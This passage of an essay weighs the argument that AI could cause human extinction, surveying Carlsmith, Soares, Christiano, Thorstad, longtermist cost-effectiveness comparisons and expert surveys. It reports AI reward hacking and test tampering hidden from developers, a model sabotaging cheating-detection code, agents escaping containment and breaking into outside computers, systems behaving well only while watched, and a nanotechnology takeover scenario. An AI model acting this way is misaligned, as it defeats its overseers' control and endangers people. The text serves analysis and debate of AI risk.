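Sometimes the score rewards the wrong behaviour. Thorstad describes an agent that earned reward for minimising the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. In other cases the score is fine, but the system learns a goal that matches the score only in training. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys came to treat the keys as valuable in themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

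Thorstad accepts that errors like these will continue, but he questions whether they will be large enough to support the argument. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, but it would not kill anyone to increase sales. The argument requires a system that gives far too little weight to human survival, or so much weight to something else that survival hardly matters. He points out that many standard examples involve very simple programs, and he expects broader training to narrow the range of mistakes, as it does in humans.

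Paul Christiano replies to this kind of optimism by pointing to how companies now train agents. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop the standard way of training models on human feedback. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) notes that developers use reinforcement learning to train agents to get as much reward as they can. An agent can earn reward for a programming task by solving it or by tampering with the test that checks the solution. If developers penalise the tampering they detect, training may favour agents that tamper and hide it. Christiano fears that agents could learn in this way to undermine human control, acquire resources and hide what they have done.

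Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested part of this idea in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training programme. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to help with code for detecting cheating, it sabotaged the work in 12% of attempts. If the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the other misbehaviour mostly disappeared.

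This is better evidence than the agent with the bucket, because the model was capable and the training tasks were real. It supports the premise that training can produce broad tendencies nobody intended. The remedy gives optimists some support, since it shows that researchers can find the cause of such a problem and fix it, at least when they already know what they are looking for.

The evidence has changed quickly. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) broke the argument into claims similar to Carlsmith's and found no public example of an AI system that sought power against its developers' wishes. During tests in 2026, AI agents escaped the environments meant to contain them and broke into the computers of outside organisations, including Hugging Face. Christiano writes that recent incidents show the danger from reward-trained agents is more than theoretical.

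He is right that the attacks strengthen the premise about training, because the developers did not intend them and failed to prevent them. They are weaker evidence for the strongest form of instrumental convergence. An agent can break into a company's computers to complete a narrow task without seeking lasting power over anyone. The attacks also do little to support the claim that AI could overpower humanity, since people discovered and stopped them.

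### A capable misaligned system could overpower humanity

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argues in a reply to Carlsmith that the main obstacle to taking over the world is thinking well enough (Soares (2021), *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*). A system with an internet connection can get money anonymously and hire people who never meet it, for instance to make molecules to order. Soares expects that a good enough designer could build microscopic machines that spread unnoticed into everyone's blood and then kill everyone at once.

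Carlsmith agrees that nanotechnology and engineered diseases are especially frightening, but finds AI catastrophe scenarios harder to construct without them. He also questions the sudden jump in ability that Soares expects. Soares argues that a nanotechnology design that is only 90% finished is useless for causing such a catastrophe. Carlsmith answers that technologies usually improve gradually. The first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and it took years before one could cross the Atlantic. If AI systems improve in the same way, people will meet weaker versions of the threat first and will have their own AI systems to help defend them.

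In Carlsmith's scenario, many systems deployed by different companies and governments could each gain influence that people fail to take back, so no single system has to defeat everyone. Even so, he sees a very large gap between systems that cause a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and systems that disempower all of humanity.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a capable AI system is not necessarily a powerful one, because it has only as much influence as people give it or fail to keep from it. They think organisations will demand reliable performance in minor tasks before trusting a system with important ones. They want to limit what systems can access, monitor them, and strengthen the defences of likely targets, instead of relying on the systems to have safe goals.

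These measures would help even if nobody solved alignment. They are less reliable against a system that behaves well because it is being watched. Carlsmith points out that such a system might keep behaving well long after its release, until it has a better chance of success. The 2026 incidents are also a warning about access controls, because the agents reached computers they had no permission to enter.

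Even complete loss of control would not necessarily mean extinction. Pessimists argue that a system with no concern for people would kill them, either deliberately, to stop them from interfering or building a rival, or as a side effect of using the Earth's land and energy for something else. But a system that gave human survival even a little weight might spare people, since keeping some alive would take almost none of its resources. Christiano writes that after a loss of control "most people could die". Carlsmith's estimate counts any permanent and unintended loss of power by nearly all humans, so the risk of extinction alone must be lower than his total.

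### Correction may come too late

People usually make technology safe by learning from accidents, as when engineers investigate a plane crash and change the design. Carlsmith expected a good number of "warning shots", meaning serious but survivable failures of AI systems, and thought that people would respond to some of them. He thought that if a system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, the response would include research bans, intense international cooperation and perhaps threats to bomb computing centres.

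Soares thinks governments would waste any warning they got. He notes that even after Covid-19 they did not ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although the benefits are doubtful and only a handful of academics defend them. AI has far richer defenders and obvious benefits. Carlsmith finds the comparison fairly compelling, but notes that the public reacted strongly to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. Soares also doubts that AI will kill millions of people without killing everyone, because few systems would be capable of the first but not the second.

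Rapid progress would leave less time for any of this. Christiano reports that OpenAI predicts it might be able to automate AI research completely within 18 months. His own forecast is several months to several years. Once AI research is automated, a better AI system would also be a better AI researcher, and a company could run a great many copies of it to build the next system. If this feedback is strong enough, he expects more progress in algorithms within six months than in the roughly nine years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes the result would be superintelligence.

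Thorstad argues against this idea, known as an intelligence explosion, in "Against the singularity hypothesis" (2025). Research tends to get harder as it advances, because people find the easiest improvements first. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip for decades, but each doubling now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress can also stall when one input is scarce. An AI company with unlimited researchers would still have to wait for chips and for its experiments to finish. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), which surveys these criticisms, adds that a system that changes itself faces the problem of finding out whether the change was an improvement.

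*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) illustrates diminishing returns with arithmetic. If a system's first improvement raises its ability by half, and each later improvement is half as large as the one before, the gains are ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on. The system can improve forever without doubling its original ability.

The time between improvements also matters. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), ability would become infinite in a finite time, a singularity, only if the intervals between improvements add up to a finite total and the improvements themselves add up to an infinite one. If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years. If the intervals instead shrink as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, they add up to an infinite time, and no singularity occurs however large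 each improvement is.

The extinction argument does not require infinite growth, which is physically impossible. Ten doublings would multiply ability by about a thousand, and if they happened within a year, few governments could pass a law in time. The argument depends on whether better AI researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down, and for how long. Thorstad has shown that nobody should take this for granted. Christiano calls the evidence very uncertain and says only that the feedback might be strong enough to overcome both diminishing returns and shortages of computing power.

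*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) takes a firmer view, reporting that every experiment on self-improvement had levelled off after one or two cycles while humans kept control of training. This is evidence against the idea of a lone program rewriting itself without limit, but it is less relevant to a company that gradually hands its research to AI agents. The paper also predates the agents of 2026.

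### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith used his version of the argument to estimate the risk. His six steps divide the subject differently from the six premises above, and two of them concern what companies will build and why. The table gives his probability for each step by 2070, assuming that all the earlier steps have happened. The last column, calculated from his probabilities, shows what the overall probability would be if that step were certain and the others stayed the same.

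| Step | Carlsmith's probability | Total if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, plan, and understand power | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
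| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

Multiplying the steps gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. Someone who is sure that companies will build such systems can set the first factor to 1, which raises the total to about 8%. This leaves the other factors unchanged, although early arrival would probably make them worse by giving researchers less time to solve alignment.

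The two steps at 40% could raise the total the most. These are the difficulty of building systems that do not seek power and the growth of the damage into total disempowerment. Making either certain raises the total from 5% to about 13%, and making both certain raises it to 32%. If the first step is certain too, the total is 49%. So a reader who thinks 5% is much too low probably disagrees with Carlsmith more about alignment or humanity's ability to recover than about whether companies will build powerful AI.

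Carlsmith warned readers not to put much weight on the figures. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also noted that most of the people he discussed AI with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. In May 2022 he raised his total to over 10%, without publishing new figures for the steps. By November 2025 he was writing of a "double-digit" probability that technology of the kind Anthropic builds destroys humanity's future (Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*).

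### Does multiplying steps make the risk look too small?

Soares thinks Carlsmith's method almost guarantees a low answer, because a cautious person who is unsure about a step tends to give it a probability near one half. Six such steps multiply to 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, while three multiply to 1 in 8, or 12.5%. The answer therefore depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy.

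Soares's own estimate was lower when he divided Carlsmith's argument into more steps. In a three-step version, he gave the steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. With all six steps, he got about 69%. He considers both totals too low.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps works only if each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. In an invented example, there is an even chance that we live in a dangerous world, where alignment is hard and institutions respond badly. In that world, two of the steps each have a 70% chance of happening. In a safer world, each has a 10% chance. Averaged over both worlds, each step has a 40% chance, and multiplying 40% by 40% gives 16%. But the chance that both happen is half of 49% plus half of 1%, which is 25%. Once the first step has happened, we are probably in the dangerous world, so the probability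 of the second rises from 40% to over 60%.

Carlsmith knew about this problem, and he meant each probability to take the earlier steps into account. He also tried a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is some evidence that the number of steps did not determine his answer, although he admitted that he had grown used to thinking in six. He added that some predictions consist of many separate claims whose probabilities should be multiplied, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He also doubted that a common cause links his steps very strongly, since the difficulty of alignment has little to do with how well governments respond.

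Soares replies that survival also requires several things to go right. He imagines a cautious person giving humanity a 50% chance of at least 20 years to prepare, a 75% chance that alignment is fairly easy, and a 60% chance of a competent research culture. If survival requires all three, its probability is only 22.5%. Carlsmith objects that people might well survive without all three, for instance if alignment is so easy that even a careless field manages it. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* shares Soares's worry for a different reason. It argues that Carlsmith should ask whether people will reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than whether they will avoid a catastrophe. People could survive one dangerous decade and still not have reached that state.

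The fallacy is therefore a good reason to distrust 5% as a precise figure, but not to accept 77%. Soares's own estimate depends on his view that alignment is extremely hard, which he has to argue for separately.

### Near-certain doom or a meaningful risk

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They do not claim to know when someone will build one, and they think governments can still prevent it.

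Their case for near-certainty starts from how companies make AI systems. Engineers understand the training process but not the mind it produces, so the authors describe AI as grown rather than designed. They compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had more surviving children, yet it produced people who use contraception and put artificial sweeteners in their coffee. The authors argue that an AI system's eventual preferences would be at least as hard to predict from its training, and that very few of the arrangements of the world it might prefer include living, flourishing people.

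The authors also think that humanity gets only one attempt. Researchers can test their methods on weak systems, but the methods must work the first time on a system strong enough to kill everyone, which differs from the weak ones in ways nobody has been able to study. The authors compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back to repair. They think we can be confident of losing to a superintelligence without knowing how, just as an amateur can expect to lose to the best chess program without predicting its moves.

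Carlsmith had already disputed the comparison with evolution in his exchange with Soares. Human developers can watch for a gap between the goals they intend and those an AI system acquires, and adjust its training environment to close it. Natural selection involved no such monitoring or correction. He gives some weight to the possibility that AI systems will mostly do what people train them to do. The analogy shows that selecting for one thing can produce a desire for another, but not that this must happen when intelligent people are trying to prevent it, so it is too weak a basis for near-certainty.

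Christiano is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares than his calmer language suggests. He too expects humanity to lose control permanently if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, and he does not think the AI industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. But he puts the overall risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. These figures can't be compared directly with the book's claim, because they include the chance that nobody builds superintelligence that soon or that developers improve alignment first.

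The main disagreement is about how much developers can still do. Christiano thinks they can make their systems safer, share evidence about the dangers, slow down where necessary, and prepare the way for the national and international coordination he also believes is necessary. Yudkowsky and Soares expect safety work on present methods to fail when it matters, so they call for a halt. An important test is whether methods that remove misbehaviour from one generation of AI systems still work on the next, more capable one. Repeated success would weaken the case for near-certain doom, although Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that no number of successes with weaker systems can prove that the methods will work on the first system able to defeat humanity.

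## The argument that preventing AI extinction should come first

A person can accept the whole argument that AI might kill everyone and still give her money to malaria charities. How likely AI is to kill everyone is a factual question, but deciding whether preventing that matters more than preventing malaria also takes moral judgment. Someone who puts the risk at 20% may still give to other causes because she thinks nothing a donor could pay for would reduce it, while someone who puts it at 0.1% may rank it first because so much would be lost.

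### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists can turn their shorthand for a good cause, "important, neglected, and tractable", into a number. They usually call importance "scale", and tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve. They multiply scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order:

good done by an extra dollar = good from solving 1% of the problem × percentage of the problem solved by 1% more resources × percentage increase in resources from an extra dollar.

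The last factor, neglectedness, shrinks as a field grows. In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) called Open Philanthropy the only major foundation with a focus on AI safety and policy, and put its spending on them at under $30m a year. Another $1m would have added more than 3% to that budget. The same funder expects to give over $1bn in 2026, so another $1m would add less than 0.1% and, if nothing else had changed, do about a thirtieth as much good. The field's past neglectedness therefore can't justify a grant today, though tractability may have risen since 2021 because researchers can now study capable AI agents that did not exist then.

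Expected value is a way to compare sure benefits with uncertain ones. You multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Rescuing ten people for certain and taking a 1% chance of rescuing 1,000 both have an expected value of ten lives.

### The case from future generations

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argues that safety matters far more than speed in developing the technology to settle other stars. He supposes that our supercluster of galaxies has about ten trillion stars and that each could support ten billion people, so every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. This is a reason to hurry, but galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the potential lives, while extinction would lose all of them. He calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage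 point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. Their main estimate of the expected number of future people is 10²⁴, which allows for settlement in space and for conscious digital minds. Their low estimate is 10¹⁸. Their restricted estimate is 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, which assumes that humans stay on Earth and last about a million years, like a typical mammal species.

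They also have to show that people today can affect anything so distant. Most effects of our actions fade, but a few conditions last once they begin. Extinction is permanent, and an AI system with complete power over civilisation might keep that power indefinitely. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and think that $1bn of careful spending would cut that risk by at least a hundredth. The money would therefore have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The table shows what they think $100 would achieve, in lives saved or the equivalent.

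| Use of $100 | Main estimate | Low estimate | Restricted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding dangerous asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Malaria nets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the restricted estimate, only AI safety beats malaria nets, and it has the weakest evidence of the four. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth and what it costs to look for them, but Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists for AI safety, so they rely on expert opinion and on guesses they consider cautious.

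They also assume that a person's well-being matters equally no matter when that person lives. If we discounted the future by 1% a year, someone alive in 1,000 years would count for about 1/21,000 as much as someone alive now, and the argument would fail. Most moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting, for much the same reason that Singer gave no weight to distance.

Other critics deny that it is bad if future people never exist, since nobody would be there to miss out. Greaves and MacAskill reply that an AI takeover need not leave the future empty. A huge population, whose lives could go well or badly, might live under a system with bad goals or a dictator who used AI to seize permanent power. This reply gives a good reason to work on AI safety, but it does not show that extinction is worse than other catastrophes.

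Even a successful longtermist argument may justify less than it seems to. It could, for example, support spending the next billion dollars on AI safety but not the next trillion. Greaves and Tarsney's *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* distinguishes the minimal longtermism that the standard arguments establish from a more expansive view that would call for much more investment. Greaves and MacAskill themselves are unsure whether their thesis would hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects.

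### The case from people now alive

A simpler argument counts only people alive today. Extinction would kill all of them, about eight billion people. Bostrom also considered this version, when the world had about six billion people. He estimated that extinction would cost each of them 40 years of life on average, a disaster he thought comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. Someone who cares only about existing people should therefore treat the risk as very important, but not as outweighing everything else.

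Counting only existing people can also be a reason to develop technology faster. If advanced technology could greatly extend human life, some people lose their chance to benefit with every year of delay. Bostrom concluded that someone with this view has to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the danger of dying of old age before the technology arrives.

Suppose that AI has a 5% chance of killing all eight billion people, and that a $1bn programme can cut that chance to 4.95%. Expected deaths would fall from 400 million to 396 million, so the programme would save 4 million lives in expectation. Carlsmith's calculation also came to about 5%, but that figure included outcomes in which humanity permanently loses power without going extinct.

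| Part of the 5% risk removed by $1bn | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 4,000,000 | $250 |
| One thousandth | 400,000 | $2,500 |
| One ten-thousandth | 40,000 | $25,000 |
| One hundred-thousandth | 4,000 | $250,000 |

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the average cost of saving a life in 2022–2024 at from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for malaria nets. The AI programme is more cost-effective than all of GiveWell's top charities if it removes more than 1/1,400 of the risk, and less cost-effective than all of them if it removes less than 1/2,200.

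Nobody knows which side of that line a real programme would fall on. Researchers can measure the effect of malaria nets by comparing deaths in places with and without them, but they have no such comparison for a research grant's effect on the risk of extinction. The 5% is also uncertain, and a tenfold error in it would change the cost tenfold, but people have at least broken that figure into steps and argued about each one. The estimate that $1bn would remove 1% of the risk is Greaves and MacAskill's own judgement, and a sceptic could choose a figure a thousand times smaller with just as much data to support it.

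The malaria figures also have weaknesses. GiveWell (2021) calls its estimates "often highly uncertain" and expects costs to rise as donors fully fund the best opportunities. Counting years of life instead of lives would favour malaria charities, because they mostly save young children. If a child gains 60 years and the average victim of extinction loses Bostrom's figure of 40, the AI programme would have to remove 50% more risk to match the malaria charities.

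A billion dollars is now a realistic sum for either cause. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* records $427m directed to charities in a year and forecasts that the total will approach or exceed $1bn in 2026. GiveWell expects its largest grant so far, $276m for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, to prevent about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced that the year's allocation would rise from $175m to $1bn, though it describes the increase as a one-off. Coefficient Giving, the movement's biggest funder, is giving roughly equal sums to AI safety and to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, so it is not acting as if all its money should go to preventing extinction.

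### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

In the story called Pascal's mugging, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks a man for his wallet and promises to come back with an astronomical reward. The man is almost sure the promise is a lie. But the mugger can keep raising the reward until even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it has a higher expected value than the wallet, and a man who always follows expected value will hand the wallet over. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for this willingness to give up a sure good for a tiny chance of an enormous one.

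Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but if you take it, a thousand people will almost certainly die and no one will be saved. Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism, the willingness to favor such gambles, as one of the most likely ways for their argument to fail.

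One reply, from the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, is that avoiding fanaticism is worse. Someone with a modest, certain benefit could trade it for a much bigger one that is very slightly less likely, then make the same kind of trade again and again. Each trade looks like an improvement, but after enough of them the person is left with a minute chance of a vast benefit. To avoid that, they have to refuse one of the trades, which means saying that no prize, however large, could make up for a trivial loss of probability.

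Greaves and MacAskill also deny that the probabilities are extremely small. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, yet people don't consider it fanatical to wear a helmet. Their figure for spending $1bn, a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the difference, is ten times higher. A $10,000 donation has only a one-in-ten-billion chance, and they concede that the charge of fanaticism is stronger in that case.

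Fanaticism is a much smaller problem for the argument from people now alive. In the first row of the worked example, the programme has a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving everyone, and governments often prepare for disasters less likely than that. In the last row, the chance is 1 in 2 million. Longtermists who use the main estimate also rely on speculation about settling the galaxy to make the stakes so large.

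### How much a saved future is worth

Thorstad challenges the size of the prize in "High Risk, Low Reward" (2023). Suppose that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and that each century it survives has value v. The expected value of the future is then

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r) ÷ r.

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. A programme that eliminated this century's risk but left later risk unchanged would raise that to five. If the risk is 1%, the same programme would raise the value from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, and a programme that removes a fraction f of this century's risk gains only f × v, where v is the value of one century. Higher risk makes preventing extinction now more urgent, but it also shortens the future that would be saved, and the two effects cancel out.

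Longtermists can reply that we live in a "time of perils", when the risk is high but will soon fall close to zero. If so, surviving this century secures an enormous future. Thorstad answers that the risk would have to fall very far and stay low for a very long time, and he thinks the reasons for expecting this are weak. An aligned superintelligence might protect humanity from later dangers, but people who fear AI would be relying on a very optimistic prediction.

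If there is no time of perils, the case for AI safety loses its astronomical numbers but can still be strong. Whether it ranks first again depends on tractability, or how much of the risk the money can remove. Suppose there are ten billion lives per century and AI accounts for all of this century's extinction risk. A $1bn programme that removes 1% of the risk is worth 100 million lives, at $10 each. If it removes only 0.001%, it is worth 100,000 lives at $10,000 each, about two or three times what GiveWell's top charities spend to save a life.

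### Not knowing what the money will do

Greaves and MacAskill address the worry that we are clueless about the distant effects of our actions. They give the example of a medieval European who wanted to help people centuries later. He would probably not have thought of funding science, and might have paid to spread Christianity by force. Greaves and MacAskill reply that we can only act on the possibilities we know about, with some allowance for those we have missed. The accidental effects of a choice, such as which people happen to be born, are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out in expectation. They think it is too pessimistic to hold that money for AI safety is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

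Efforts to make AI safer could backfire, though. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea* (2026), an Economist editorial republished by the Hindustan Times, says that effective altruists helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic because they wanted people who understood the dangers to control AI. It adds that they have probably accelerated AI's progress by creating more competition. If so, some of their efforts may have increased the risk. The worked example leaves out this possibility, since the programme does at least a little good in every row.

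Greaves and MacAskill describe a case in which they would be wrong. Suppose the future holds only 10¹⁴ people, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1bn removes 0.001% of that chance. Spending $100 on AI safety then saves a thousandth of a life, 1/25 of what the same money saves through malaria nets. They call this combination unreasonable, but admit that the issue is contentious. A 0.001% chance of catastrophe is hard to defend after the incidents of 2026. But no one has the evidence to rule out that $1bn would remove only 0.001% of the chance, the same figure as in the last row of the worked example.

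### Family, country and consent

Most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers. The Economist's editorial complains that effective altruists' calculations downplay duties such as keeping promises and looking after one's family. Greaves and MacAskill accept that perhaps a parent may always save her own child, whatever else is at stake. They claim only that we ought to choose one of the best options when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and doing so breaks no serious moral rule. A woman who has already decided how much to give away does not wrong her family by giving it to AI safety rather than to another cause.

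Loyalty to family or country is a weak objection to the argument from people now alive, because extinction would kill one's family and compatriots too. If $1bn removed just a hundred-thousandth of a 5% extinction risk, it would save an expected 170 lives among the roughly 340 million people in the United States, at about $5.9m each. American agencies commonly value a prevented death at more than $10m when they assess regulations. A programme that saves far fewer lives per dollar than malaria nets could therefore be worth funding for a government that cared only about its own citizens, unless it had better ways to protect them.

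Democratic legitimacy is a more serious problem. Future people cannot vote, and someone who claims to act for trillions of them may stop listening to the living. The editorial cites Lenin's belief that intellectuals understood the workers' interests better than the workers did, and raises the concern that many effective altruists in Silicon Valley trust only themselves with AI. Greaves and MacAskill answer a related worry, that longtermism could justify atrocities, by noting that France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. That does not resolve the problem of legitimacy, because a small group can take decisions away from everyone else without committing atrocities.

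The moral argument is about what matters most, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to impose the answer. Private donors can fund safety research without anyone's permission, but a law that stops companies from building certain AI systems needs public consent. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. If they are right, longtermists have good reason to persuade voters and legislatures instead of bypassing them. The objection also applies to the companies, because building a system with even a small chance of killing everyone imposes that risk on people who never agreed to it.

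### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

AI already harms people. Software that helps to make decisions about them can reproduce social prejudices, and people use AI to make fake pornography and spread false information. AI ethics researchers such as Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argue that talk of extinction diverts attention from these documented harms to speculative ones, and that this suits technology companies. A company that warns about its future products makes them sound powerful, and it may face fewer questions about the ones it sells now. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in Nature that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects that rich people in the global North try to reduce future suffering while overlooking suffering that is already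 happening in poorer countries. (Critics who trace the fear of extinction to a bundle of ideologies they call TESCREAL make a separate charge.)

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the claim into causal steps and questions each one. Critics say, for example, that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment. But ChatGPT may have attracted the investment by impressing people, and the faster development that followed may have caused the fear of extinction. Even if talk of extinction did attract investment, that alone would not stop anyone from dealing with biased software.

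The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

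As expected, the headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. The second experiment gave the critics some support, because participants who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment, where participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

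This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or false information. We can learn little from it about funding or legislation, because participants can rate both dangers as serious, while foundations have limited money and parliaments have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the experiments, and also reports that Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

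Whether money for extinction risk displaces work on present harms depends on what the donors would otherwise have funded. Coefficient Giving's most obvious alternatives to AI safety are global health and animal welfare, so its AI grants may take more money from malaria charities than from researchers who study biased software. For legislation, the question is whether bills on present harms stalled because lawmakers turned to extinction. Some lawmakers have worried about such a distraction. A House of Lords report called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned policymakers not to let them distract from cyber attacks, child abuse material and disinformation, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

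Work on the two kinds of danger can also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. False information that weakens trust in government, for instance, could make it harder to respond to a pandemic or a dangerous AI system. But research on controlling superintelligence will not help someone who was refused a loan by a biased program, so donors and governments still have to choose how much to spend on each.

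## How probable people judge extinction to be

Many people outside effective altruism and the rationalist community also think AI could wipe out humanity, though people inside the movements tend to give higher probabilities. Estimates from people who have studied AI range from nearly zero (Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist). Carlsmith's 5% is close to several averages from surveys and forecasting projects. Many of those averages can't be compared directly, because they often refer to different outcomes over different periods.

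### What the figures refer to

Some researchers ask only about extinction, while AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who expects AI systems to take control forever but leave people alive would give AI Impacts a high probability, but a low one if asked only about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, also asks about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

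Writers often treat extinction and existential catastrophe as the same thing. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at one in six, with AI accounting for about ten percentage points. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) presents his estimate as a probability of extinction, though Ord also counted outcomes in which people survive but humanity permanently loses its prospects.

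The table gives medians, with two exceptions. Ord's figure is his own estimate, and the figure from the forecasting website Metaculus is AI's approximate share of a 5% average for all causes.

| Date | Who | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI researchers | "Extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" result of advanced AI | No date | 5% |
| 2020 | Toby Ord | Existential catastrophe from AI | Next 100 years | 10% |
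| 2021 | People working on long-term AI risk | Future drastically worse because AI systems do not do what their operators intend | No date | 30% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2022 | AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI | No date | 5% |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI | No date | 10% |
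| February 2026 | 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
| March 2026 | Metaculus users | Extinction or near-extinction from AI | 2100 | about 3% |
| May–June 2026 | Expert panel | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

Participants in the 2022 tournament estimated the chances of extinction and catastrophe separately. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 2%, and the AI experts put it at 12%. Both groups considered extinction at most a quarter as likely as a catastrophe. We can't apply that ratio to AI Impacts' surveys, because they also count permanent disempowerment, which need not kill anyone, but it is a reason not to read the researchers' 10% as a 10% chance of extinction.

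### What AI researchers think

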